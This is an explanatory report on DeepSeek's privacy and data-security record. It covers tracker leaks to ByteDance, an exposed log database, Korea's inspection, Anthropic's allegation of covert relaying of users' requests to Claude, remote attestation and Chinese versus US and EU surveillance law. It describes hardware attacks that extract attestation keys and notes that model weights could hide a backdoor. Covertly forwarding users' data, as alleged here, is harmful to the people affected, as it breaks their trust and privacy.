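Feroot deciphered deliberately obscured code on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to login and identity systems run by China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. The US Federal Communications Commission refused China Mobile permission to operate in the country in 2019, citing national security. Tau (2025) reported Feroot's finding for the Associated Press in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*.

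Joel Reardon, whose test of this code is mentioned earlier, and another academic, Serge Egelman, confirmed the links for the agency. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile. In its own announcement (Tsarynny, 2025, in *AP News*), Feroot also acknowledged that it had detected no transfer during logins in North America. Nobody involved could rule out transfers for other users.

Some later accounts go further than this evidence. The headline of Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile* attributes the transfer to a report, but the article describes only code capable of sending the data. It also repeats an ABC News warning that Chinese state systems might see users' search queries, although the code Feroot found was part of account creation and login, not chat. Kaspersky's guide also states that some data ends up on China Mobile's servers.

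Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, told the Associated Press that it was hard to believe the code was there by accident. The code was almost certainly deliberate, but it may have had an ordinary purpose. Websites can check with a mobile carrier that a person has the phone number they entered, and DeepSeek may have included the code for China Mobile's customers. That would explain why people logging in from North America didn't trigger the code. Developers also often make login code hard to read to keep out bots.

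If this explanation is right, China Mobile would learn that the holder of a certain phone number was signing in to DeepSeek. This matters a great deal to a dissident in China but much less to an American with an American number. Logging in with a China Mobile number while recording the traffic would test the explanation much better than any reported test. Until somebody does that, the finding shows that the website could connect to a state-owned company, but not that it did so to monitor foreigners.

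The same web page also collected details for a device fingerprint. Tau notes that technology companies around the world use such fingerprints for security, verification and targeted advertising.

### How American chatbots compare

NowSecure told its customers to remove the DeepSeek app, but it also wrote that many apps collect data in the same way. Ron Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital surveillance. According to the group's *China’s DeepSeek AI is watching what you type* (2025), he argued on NBC News that American AI platforms use personal information too.

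The companies describe some similar practices. According to Kaspersky, ChatGPT and Gemini use people's chats for training by default, as DeepSeek does. Jazlan and colleagues compared the privacy policies of the 20 chatbots they tested in 2026, most of them American. Every developer said it might use personal data for at least some of a list of purposes that included analytics, advertising, personalisation and safety. Eight described the kinds of company that might receive data but didn't name the ones the researchers had seen receiving it. Anthropic, by contrast, listed many of the outside companies on Claude's website and the data each received.

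Some American websites also shared more about a user's identity than DeepSeek's did in that test. Character.AI sent the user's email address, network address and browser details to Statsig, a company that helps developers test new features. Perplexity sent a hash of the user's email address to Singular, an advertising analytics company. Because the same email address always produces the same hash, Singular could recognise that user on any other site that sent it the hash. Researchers found DeepSeek's website sharing an email address only in the later of the two studies compared earlier.

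ByteDance also received data from American users of other chatbots. Bekos and colleagues counted the requests that 25 general-purpose chatbot websites sent to trackers. Google received more than 40% of them, Microsoft 12.2%, ByteDance 8.6% and Meta 8.3%. Writesonic, a writing tool that isn't Chinese, sent chat titles or prompts, together with the user's email address, to six companies including ByteDance, so avoiding DeepSeek is not enough to keep a chat away from Chinese trackers.

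DeepSeek stands out most clearly for where its data goes. NowSecure illustrated why this matters with a hypothetical example in which two people ask DeepSeek the same question about nanoparticles. Based on the device data, one appears to be a student. The other has a new iPad connected through FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, which makes them look like a much better target for a spy. Even if the app collected this data for ordinary commercial reasons, an intelligence agency that obtained it could use it to pick out the second person.

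### Later tests and fixes

DeepSeek has updated its apps many times since early 2025. No public retest of the iPhone app shows whether it still sends unencrypted requests, uses the fixed key or stores passwords, and DeepSeek has not publicly said that it fixed these problems. KrebsOnSecurity asked the company for comment at the time, but its article includes no reply. Taiwan's inspection later in 2025 covered the app, but the published scores don't show whether these flaws remained. An employer that wants to know would have to test the current version.

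More recently, in their May 2026 test of the website, Bekos and colleagues saw chat titles and the user's email address go to ByteDance. They found that DeepSeek bases each chat's title on the prompt and uses that title for the web page. Volcengine's script reads the page title, as analytics scripts do on ordinary websites, and sends it to ByteDance. It did so when the user submitted a prompt or switched to another chat, but not when they scrolled or deleted a chat.

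A chatbot's page title can be a short summary of somebody's medical problem, whereas a shopping site's might be "Men's running shoes". Bekos and colleagues concluded that such leaks were inadvertent, because the trackers were working as usual on a kind of website they weren't designed for. The researchers found the same mechanism on American sites. They notified every company whose site was still leaking. Seven responded, including the developer of Kimi, but the researchers don't list DeepSeek among them.

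According to Christakis, DeepSeek blocked transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the company that operates Volcengine, after a Korean regulator intervened in 2025. Bekos and colleagues tested from the US, so the block may have applied only to Korean users. Either way, DeepSeek continued to share data with ByteDance.

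## What happens to the data on the server

A recording of a phone's traffic ends at DeepSeek's servers, so it can't show whether the company then logs a prompt, trains on it or sends it to another company. If a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her screen, but she can't tell whether the company erased it or only hid it. An employee who reads her chats in the company's database leaves no trace on her phone either.

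Outsiders can partly test whether DeepSeek trains on users' chats. A user could type a made-up fact that appears nowhere else, such as the name of an imaginary lighthouse keeper, and wait for DeepSeek's next model. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the user could download that model and measure whether it assigns the invented name a higher probability than similar names they never typed. A clearly higher probability would be good evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the chat. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that it hadn't, because training on a sentence once often leaves no measurable trace in a model.

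Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's servers comes from a security lapse, a Korean inspection, and an accusation by an American company that says it received the data.

### The database that Wiz found

In late January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked for parts of DeepSeek's systems that anyone could reach from the internet. They found about 30 subdomains (addresses ending in deepseek.com), most of which led to harmless pages such as the chat page and the documentation. Web servers normally accept connections on two numbered channels, ports 80 and 443. The researchers tried others and found that ports 8123 and 9000 were open. These led to a ClickHouse database, which companies often use to store logs. The database had no password.

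ClickHouse lets people run database commands from a web page. The researchers used this to list the tables and found one called "log_stream", which held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. The entries included chats in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's API and details of its internal systems. According to Wiz, anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it and, depending on its settings, might also have copied passwords and files from the server. The researchers say they only listed what was there.

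Wiz reported the problem to DeepSeek, which "promptly secured" the database. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Reuters that DeepSeek did so in less than an hour. Fortune (2025) covered the discovery on 31 January. It is unclear how long the database had been open. Wiz found it within minutes, so other people may have found it too. Only DeepSeek's connection records could show whether they did.

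The discovery showed that at least some of DeepSeek's services logged users' chats in readable form, so any employee with access to the database could have read them. The table probably covered only a small part of the service, because a million entries is not many for such a popular chatbot, and a single request can produce several. The table doesn't show how long DeepSeek kept its logs, because the company may have deleted everything from before 6 January or started using the table that day.

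American chatbots have also exposed user data by accident. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. DeepSeek made a more basic mistake by leaving a database open without a password, but that isn't evidence either way about whether it gave data to anyone on purpose.

### The Korean inspection

South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, began questioning DeepSeek soon after the app launched there in January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the commission sent its questions by email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. On 15 February the company withdrew the app from Korean app stores, though people who already had it could keep using it.

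On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the US without asking or telling the users. One of the four was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance company behind Volcengine. It received information about users' devices and the text of their prompts.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), DeepSeek replied that Volcengine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that the transfers helped it improve security and the app's interface. The commission answered that those purposes did not require whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April according to the newspaper and to Christakis and Raj, but on 10 March according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

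When Antil tested the Android app in January, he saw it send device data to ByteDance, but no prompts. DeepSeek's servers may have forwarded the prompts afterwards, which would fit the company's description of Volcengine as a cloud service. The app may also have behaved differently in Korea than in his test in California.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that the commission's investigators had detected undisclosed connections to ByteDance's servers before DeepSeek withdrew the app. Nam Seok, who headed the investigation, said DeepSeek had also handed over documents about its transfers abroad. A company has little reason to invent a transfer that embarrasses it, so the commission's finding is probably sound. It may still be incomplete, because the commission could easily have missed anything DeepSeek left out.

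The inspection also largely settled whether DeepSeek collects keystroke patterns. DeepSeek told the commission that it had never collected them in any country, which agrees with Antil's test. It had written the line about them in its privacy policy before deciding what the service would collect, and has since removed it.

### What DeepSeek changed in Korea

The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts sent to Volcengine deleted immediately, find a legal basis for sending data abroad, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Such recommendations gain the force of an order if a company accepts them within ten days. DeepSeek accepted them and had 60 days to report what it had done. The commission planned at least two follow-up checks.

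The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April with a new policy, which said that data would go to three companies in China and one in the US, and that users could refuse the transfer. In March, DeepSeek had added a setting that let users keep their prompts out of training, after the commission objected to the lack of one. By then, several Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers.

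What happened to the prompts ByteDance already had is much less certain. When the app returned, an official told Asia Business Daily that the commission had not yet verified their deletion and could do so only after receiving the relevant documents (*DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Even then, the commission would be relying on documents about another company's servers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, the commission issued a further finding on DeepSeek's corrective steps in November 2025, during a competition for good administrative work. That suggests it considered the case a success, but it doesn't prove that ByteDance deleted every copy.

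Inspections like this depend on the company's cooperation. Italy's regulator also asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law didn't apply to it. Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated more in Korea partly because the Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement.

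### Anthropic's allegation

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing some users' requests to Claude and showing the users Claude's answers. The accusation appeared in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on how people had abused its models. If the accusation is true, some people who chose a Chinese model unknowingly sent their text to an American company as well.

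According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, tagged the people who used these tools, and relayed requests from some of those users to Claude Opus. Anthropic says the relayed material included the full specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI project and working login details for a Russian government database.

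Moonshot allegedly did the same with Kimi users. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 relayed requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts that it considers fraudulent. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of something different: saving its users' conversations and later running them through Claude to produce training data. It found no sign that these users received Claude's answers. Many of them had reached Xiaomi's models through services popular in the US and Europe that pass requests to whichever model a customer picks, but Anthropic had no indication that the material included Americans' data.

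| Company | What it allegedly did with users' requests | Did users see Claude's answers? | Total exchanges Anthropic attributes to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Relayed those of selected users of coding tools | Yes | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Relayed customers' requests and saved some of the exchanges | Yes | Over 23 million from May to July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Saved conversations and ran them through Claude later | No | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April 2026 |

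The totals in the last column include everything the companies allegedly did to collect Claude's output, so they are not counts of users' requests. For DeepSeek, Anthropic gives no separate figure for relayed requests, and the number of people affected is unknown.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic can see what arrives at its own servers, so it is well placed to report on it. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and its main complaint is a trade dispute about training on American models' outputs. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that experts in that dispute had already questioned the evidence for a US claim against Moonshot in July.

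Anthropic's hardest task was to work out who had sent the requests, because they came through proxy services, which resell access to Claude and hide the real customer. Several companies can also share one service. Anthropic found that some accounts in a group used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It says it has "high confidence" in its conclusions, but hasn't published the requests or the technical evidence that links them to each company.

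Anthropic also describes how DeepSeek tagged users but does not explain how it knows. The tagging would have happened on DeepSeek's servers, though the tags may have remained in the requests that reached Claude. Claude Code may also have marked prompts. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records an allegation from June that the tool secretly added information about China-linked users' systems to their prompts. If that is true, Anthropic might have recognised prompts from Claude Code that users had meant for DeepSeek, but this is speculation.

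The details make it less likely that Anthropic invented the story, because the Chinese technology company and the police engineers it describes could check whether they had given those documents to DeepSeek. Chinese authorities could ask them too, and a false account would embarrass Anthropic. It is reasonable to think that some relaying took place, but how it worked and how much there was are less certain.

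Outsiders could look for relaying by sending the same prompts to DeepSeek's API and to a downloaded copy of the model, then comparing many answers. But if DeepSeek relayed only selected users' requests, this test could detect it only if the tester were one of those users.

Neither company has publicly answered the accusation. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request for comment made outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

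The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over potential data leaks to Anthropic, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named but soon focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty. *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a summary of press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that officials visited both companies' offices and that the government feared the exposure of military, police and business data to the US.

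The investigation doesn't confirm the allegation, since a regulator would probably look into a claim this serious even if it doubted it. But Chinese officials can inspect the companies' servers and question their engineers, so they could find out what happened, though they may not publish what they find.

### Audits and storage in the user's country

An independent auditor with enough access could examine data on DeepSeek's servers, which a traffic test can't reach. The auditor could follow a marked prompt through the logs, databases and backups, check which employees had opened it, and see whether it was erased after the user deleted the chat. The auditor could also record traffic leaving the data centre, which might reveal prompts being sent to Volcengine or Claude.

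Ordinary security audits usually cover much less. Many technology companies commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their security controls. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also tests whether they worked over several months. The company pays for the audit, largely decides which systems it covers, and can change its software afterward. DeepSeek does not appear to have published an independent audit of how its servers handle prompts.

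Storing data in the user's own country makes inspection easier, because local officials can visit the data centre and local courts can order the operator to produce records. It does not by itself stop staff elsewhere from logging in. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros in May 2025, largely because employees in China could access European users' data remotely. TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store this data in China, then admitted in April that it had found some there. Regulators therefore need to check a company's claims about where it stores data, as well as who can access it, but most foreign regulators can't inspect DeepSeek's machines in China.

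### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a user's computer check which program is running on a distant server. The server needs a processor that can run the program in protected memory, encrypted so that the server's owner can't simply read it. The processor then signs a statement about the program.

Suppose the employee with the confidential contract wants to use a third-party host that offers this. The check works roughly as follows:

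1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and publishes certificates that let others verify its signatures.
2. The host loads its serving program into protected memory, and the processor computes a hash of it, *m*. Changing even one line of the program would change *m*.
3. Inside the protected memory, the program creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone may use the public key, *k*, to encrypt a message, but only the matching private key, which stays in that memory, can decrypt it.
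4. The employee's computer sends the server a new random number, *r*.
5. The processor signs *m*, *r* and *k* together and sends back the signed statement.
6. Her computer verifies the signature with the chip maker's certificate. It also checks that *r* is the number it just sent, so the host can't reuse an old statement.
7. It compares *m* with the hash of a program whose source code the host has published.
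8. If everything matches, her computer encrypts the contract with *k* and sends it.

The host's other computers can relay the encrypted contract but can't read it. If the host secretly replaced the program with one that saves prompts, *m* would no longer match and her computer would not send the contract.

The comparison in step 7 is useful only if independent experts can build the program from its published source code and get the same hash. The hash should also cover the weights, or the host could swap the model without changing *m*. Large models run mostly on graphics chips, so those chips also need their own protected memory and signed statements. NVIDIA has sold chips with both since the H100.

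Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If the published program contains a line that sends every prompt to an analytics company, the processor will still sign a valid statement for it, so somebody has to read the code to find that line. Weights are harder to check, because nobody can read half a terabyte of numbers and see whether they contain a backdoor. Attestation also can't protect data after the program sends it elsewhere, for example to a search engine.

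The employee also has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They attached the equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, including some of the keys that sign attestations. A dishonest host with such a key could forge the statement in step 5. Attestation therefore protects well against careless staff and remote hackers, but less well against a host willing to tamper with its own machines.

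Some third-party hosts offer attestation for Chinese models. In 2025, Tinfoil, an American start-up, began selling access to a DeepSeek model running in protected memory. Its software checks the attestation before sending a prompt.

Among Chinese developers, Alibaba comes closest to offering verifiable protection for data on the server. Its cloud business rents out servers with protected memory and attestation, and customers can run Qwen on them. This protects companies that set up their own servers, but not people who use Alibaba's public chatbot. DeepSeek does not appear to offer attestation for its app or API.

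## Chinese law and the question of state access

DeepSeek can read the prompts on its servers, so a Chinese agency could ask the company for them without having to break any encryption. Critics of DeepSeek often argue that Chinese law would leave the company no choice but to comply, and they usually cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. For DeepSeek's users, Article 7 matters less than other provisions in that law and in two more, and less than the power officials have without any statute.

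### What the statutes require

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they learn about it secret. The article contains no procedure or penalty. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies (the state security organs and the intelligence branches of the police and the military) require any necessary help. Article 16 lets their officers, if they have the right papers, enter restricted premises, question people and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items", as translated in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

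A company that thinks an officer has exceeded these powers may complain to other authorities under Article 27. Those authorities must investigate and report back, but the law does not suspend the demand in the meantime.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, deals with data more directly. Stanford University's DigiChina project published a translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). In that translation, Article 35 requires police and state security authorities to follow "strict approval procedures" when they need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, but it doesn't mention a judge. The organisation that has the data must cooperate.

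The third statute is the Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the main additions concern state support for AI. The duty to help the police and state security remains, but has moved from Article 28 to Article 30. It applies to "network operators", which include anyone who provides a service over a network, so it covers DeepSeek. CSET's version omits the article that sets the penalty for refusing, but a Japanese translation from the trade agency JETRO (2026) includes it.

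| Provision | Who may demand help | Procedure | If the company refuses | Ways to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 14 and 16 | State security, police intelligence, military intelligence | Officers need the right papers to enter premises and take files | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution | A complaint about abuse of power |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | "Strict approval", with no court named | A fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and 10,000 to 100,000 for the managers responsible | A complaint about unlawful conduct |
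| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security | None beyond acting "in accordance with law" | An order to comply, then fines of the same size | None specific to the demand |

A company can therefore refuse and pay a fine. DeepSeek could easily afford half a million yuan (about $74,000), but its managers would probably worry more about detention.

The Data Security Law punishes a company much more harshly for giving data to a foreign government than for refusing it to the Chinese police. Article 36 forbids anyone to provide data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement without the Chinese government's approval. In serious cases the fine can reach five million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing the Chinese police, and the company can lose its licence. A Chinese summary of the rules in Pekingnology's *On cross-border data access* advises companies in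 China to send foreign investigators to the official channels between governments. A European court might therefore need the Chinese government's permission to find out who had read a user's chats.

The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep logs of how their networks run, and of security incidents, for at least six months. The rule doesn't clearly cover the text of chats, but it probably applies to some records of who connected and when.

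### Two readings of Article 7

On the broad reading of China's National Intelligence Law, an officer can demand anything from any Chinese company, which must hand it over and keep the demand secret. Murray Scot Tanner set out much of the argument for this reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, a July 2017 Lawfare article. He pointed out that the law's idea of national security covers almost any political, economic or technological matter. The law also punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but doesn't define the word, so officials could treat a failure to help as obstruction. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, notes that the May 2017 draft listed the kinds of body that had to help, including companies and political parties. The final text uses only the word "organisations", which she thinks lawmakers chose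 so that nobody could claim an exemption.

Defenders of the narrow reading point to the words "in accordance with the law". They argue that Article 7 states a general civic duty, and that an officer who wants something specific needs a power granted by another provision. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or to leak trade secrets and personal information. Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, wrote in a newspaper column that Westerners often misunderstand Article 7. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied to him.

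Most of this argument was about Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. In May 2018 two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun told the US communications regulator that the Chinese authorities could not compel Huawei to put spyware in its products. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, wrote more than ten pages on their statement and found it unconvincing, according to *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*. Huawei also cited a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech project that follows Chinese influence abroad, reports that the review carried a disclaimer that nobody should take it as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies.

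The narrow view is probably the better reading of Article 7 alone. The article looks like a statement of principle, and quoting it without Articles 8, 14 and 16 makes it sound stranger than it is. But this is little comfort to DeepSeek's users, because the specific power that the narrow reading requires exists in Article 16 and in Article 35 of the Data Security Law. The limits on purpose don't help foreigners much either, because Article 11 makes the agencies responsible for intelligence on foreign people and organisations that endanger China's security or interests.

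Huawei's case was also easier to defend than DeepSeek's would be. Huawei's lawyers were discussing whether the state could make a company sabotage equipment in other countries, which no Chinese statute explicitly mentions, whereas DeepSeek would face a request for records stored in China. Even Huawei would find such a request especially difficult to refuse, according to a Financial Times article that quoted lawyers on both sides.

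### Power without a statute

Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who edits the website China Law Translate, has argued that the intelligence law contains less than people think, but that this hardly matters. Carlsson similarly writes that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that companies find it hard to refuse the state because of basic power relations and custom, whatever the statutes contain. Officials can delay a licence, open a tax inspection or speak to an executive's family. Clarke says this is because the Chinese state "does not recognize any limits to government power".

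The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly concluded in *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) that the Communist Party uses the courts to advance its policies and departs from legal procedure when that procedure gets in the way. In testimony published by the commission, Cory (2026) said that no independent court can review the state's access to data and that no rule requires the state to disclose that access. The commission exists to look for risks from China, so its general conclusions deserve some caution. Cory's two claims are easier to check, and they fit the provisions above, none of which gives an outside judge a role or requires a public count of demands.

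Chinese companies do sometimes resist requests for data. In 2019, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly refused to share their customers' loan records with a credit agency backed by the central bank. But in 2021, after regulators had stopped its share sale, Alibaba's affiliate Ant began sending such data to the central bank. During the government's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, officials reportedly visited both companies' offices, and no report mentions a court order.

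So the dispute over Article 7 makes little difference when a powerful agency wants a particular person's chats. It may matter more when a junior police officer makes the request, because the company's lawyers can ask for the approval papers that Article 35 requires. It may also matter more when the request covers every foreign user's data, which is harder to present as necessary than a request for one account.

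The intelligence law also matters for companies that keep data outside China. Carlsson thinks it can reach the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent, since nothing in the text excludes them and the parent can instruct them to cooperate. The subsidiary might then have to break the law of the country where it operates. A Chinese developer that opened a data centre in Frankfurt would give German courts some power over the data, but officials in China would still have power over its head office.

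### Claims that DeepSeek works with the state

Beijing denies that it misuses this power. In February 2025, when several governments were restricting DeepSeek, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. The statement doesn't rule out demands under Article 35, which would be legal in China, and it covers only collecting and storing data, not handing it over.

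The best-known accusation came in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, which the US government lists as a Chinese military company. The committee also cited DeepSeek's use of tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, its collection of data on how people type, and the Chinese laws that compel companies to share data.

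Some of this evidence is now in doubt. The researchers who found the China Mobile code saw no data sent to the company, and DeepSeek later told Korea's regulator that it had never collected typing patterns. DeepSeek does store data in China, as the committee reported. The committee reasonably inferred from this and from Chinese law that the state can get the data, but it did not present a case in which the state had done so.

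In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior US State Department official as saying that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. The official went further than the committee and said that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance network. As evidence, the official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in the procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the records.

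Even if the count is right, it is evidence about the military's use of DeepSeek's models, not about user data. An army unit can download DeepSeek's weights, like anyone else, and a tender for a server to run them would mention the company's name. The official said DeepSeek's help went further and included technical services to military research institutes. That would make the Chinese military a customer, and some governments would reasonably object to buying from its supplier, but it wouldn't show that foreign users' chats had been passed to anyone. The official offered no public evidence for the claim about user data.

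Other Chinese developers face similar claims. A White House memo that leaked in November 2025 alleged that Alibaba gives customers' network addresses and payment records, among other things, to the Chinese military. Alibaba denied it, and the intelligence behind the memo is still secret.

Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek gave any foreign user's chats to the Chinese state. This is less reassuring than it would be in a country with public courts, because a company that received a demand under the intelligence law would have to keep it secret, and an employee who leaked it could go to jail. Outsiders would expect to see no evidence even if DeepSeek were handing over chats.

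Two older cases, both involving American companies, give some idea of what a handover looks like. In 2004 Yahoo's business in China gave the police account details of the journalist Shi Tao, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The public learned of Yahoo's part because the verdict mentioned it. In December 2020 US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, who worked in China as the video-call company Zoom's liaison with the authorities, and accused him of helping to shut down online meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen massacre. Zoom found that he had given the authorities data on some users, including fewer than ten outside China.

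The Zoom case is the more useful precedent for DeepSeek's foreign users. It suggests that Chinese officials sometimes want data on particular people abroad for political reasons. The case came to light only because Zoom is an American company that American prosecutors could investigate, and they have no such access to DeepSeek's office in Hangzhou.

### The comparison with American law

People who object to the focus on China often point out that a German who types a prompt into ChatGPT also sends it to a country whose intelligence agencies can demand it. This is a fair point for users outside the US. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes governments that now require local companies to store citizens' data on local servers, so that no foreign state has jurisdiction over it. One of its case studies is "Delete America", China's programme to remove American technology.

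Two American laws matter most here. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed in 2024, lets intelligence agencies compel American service providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A court that meets in secret reviews the programme's rules each year but doesn't approve individual targets, of whom there were more than 250,000 in 2023. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which deals with criminal investigations, makes clear that an American provider must produce data under its control even if it is stored in another country. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant for the content of messages.

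| | Chinese statutes | Section 702 | CLOUD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a demand? | Officials | A secret court approves the rules, not each target | Usually a judge, for the content of messages |
| Can the company go to court? | The provisions above set out no way to do so | Yes, in the secret court | Yes, in an ordinary court |
| What does the public learn? | No regular figures | The number of targets each year, and some rulings with parts removed | Companies' counts of requests, and many court records |
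| What can a foreign user do? | Complain to the Chinese authorities | In the EU, complain to a US review court that won't tell her whether anyone watched her | Very little, unless prosecutors use the data against her |

The best-known American example also involves Yahoo, which in 2007 refused an order under the law that preceded Section 702 and fought it in the secret court. Yahoo lost, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day if it didn't comply. Most of the documents stayed secret until 2014. American companies can fight such orders, but they may lose, and users may wait years to hear about it. Much of what the public knows about Section 702 first came from Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, not from official disclosure.

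The Chinese and American systems differ more in whether anyone can contest the state's access to data than in what data the state can obtain. An American judge can rule against the government, and newspapers can report the ruling. Europeans have limited legal remedies in both countries, and the American ones became somewhat weaker in January 2025, when President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees surveillance programmes and left it without a quorum.

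For a particular user, the more practical concern may be which state has a reason to read their prompts. A Uyghur activist in Munich, for example, has much more to fear from Beijing than from Washington. If she uses DeepSeek's model through an American host, China can't directly reach her prompts, but they become subject to Section 702 and the CLOUD Act.

### The EU rule on data transfers

European law applies the same test to the US and China. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may send personal data out of Europe only if the data remains protected. The simplest way to meet this test is through an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects data well enough. The Commission has issued one for the US, covering companies that join a special scheme, but not for China. An EU court upheld the US decision in September 2025.

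Without such a decision, a company can rely on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. But a contract doesn't bind the recipient's government. The EU's highest court addressed this problem in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, which also struck down an earlier arrangement with the US because of American surveillance. Under the judgment, the company that exports the data must check whether law and practice in the other country allow a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. It can add safeguards, such as encryption, but if it still can't guarantee that level, it must stop sending the data.

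The Irish Data Protection Commission applied this test to China most fully in the decision that fined TikTok 530 million euros, which it summarised in *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025). In its own assessment, TikTok had considered the National Intelligence Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on terrorism and espionage, and conceded that parts of Chinese law rule out a finding of equivalence. TikTok told the inquiry that these laws didn't matter in its case because the data was on servers in Singapore and the US, staff in China only viewed it remotely, and Chinese authorities had no legal right to data stored outside China.

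The commission answered that when an engineer in China opens a European's records, a computer in China processes them. TikTok therefore had to assess how Chinese law and practice applied to that processing, and had not done so adequately. Without a proper assessment, it couldn't choose the right safeguards or show that they worked. The commission fined TikTok 485 million euros for this failure and another 45 million for a privacy policy that had not told users about access from China.

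The summary contains no finding that the Chinese state took any European's data, and the commission didn't need one. Under the GDPR, the exporter has to show that the data is protected, so a regulator can act because the state has the power to obtain the data, without proof that it has used that power. European cases can therefore succeed on evidence that would not support the American accusations.

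The commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers. TikTok said it would appeal and warned that the decision would affect many other companies, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025). Later that year an Irish court let the transfers continue during the appeal. In July 2025 the commission opened a second inquiry, into the European data that TikTok had found on servers in China after all.

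### Italy and Berlin against DeepSeek

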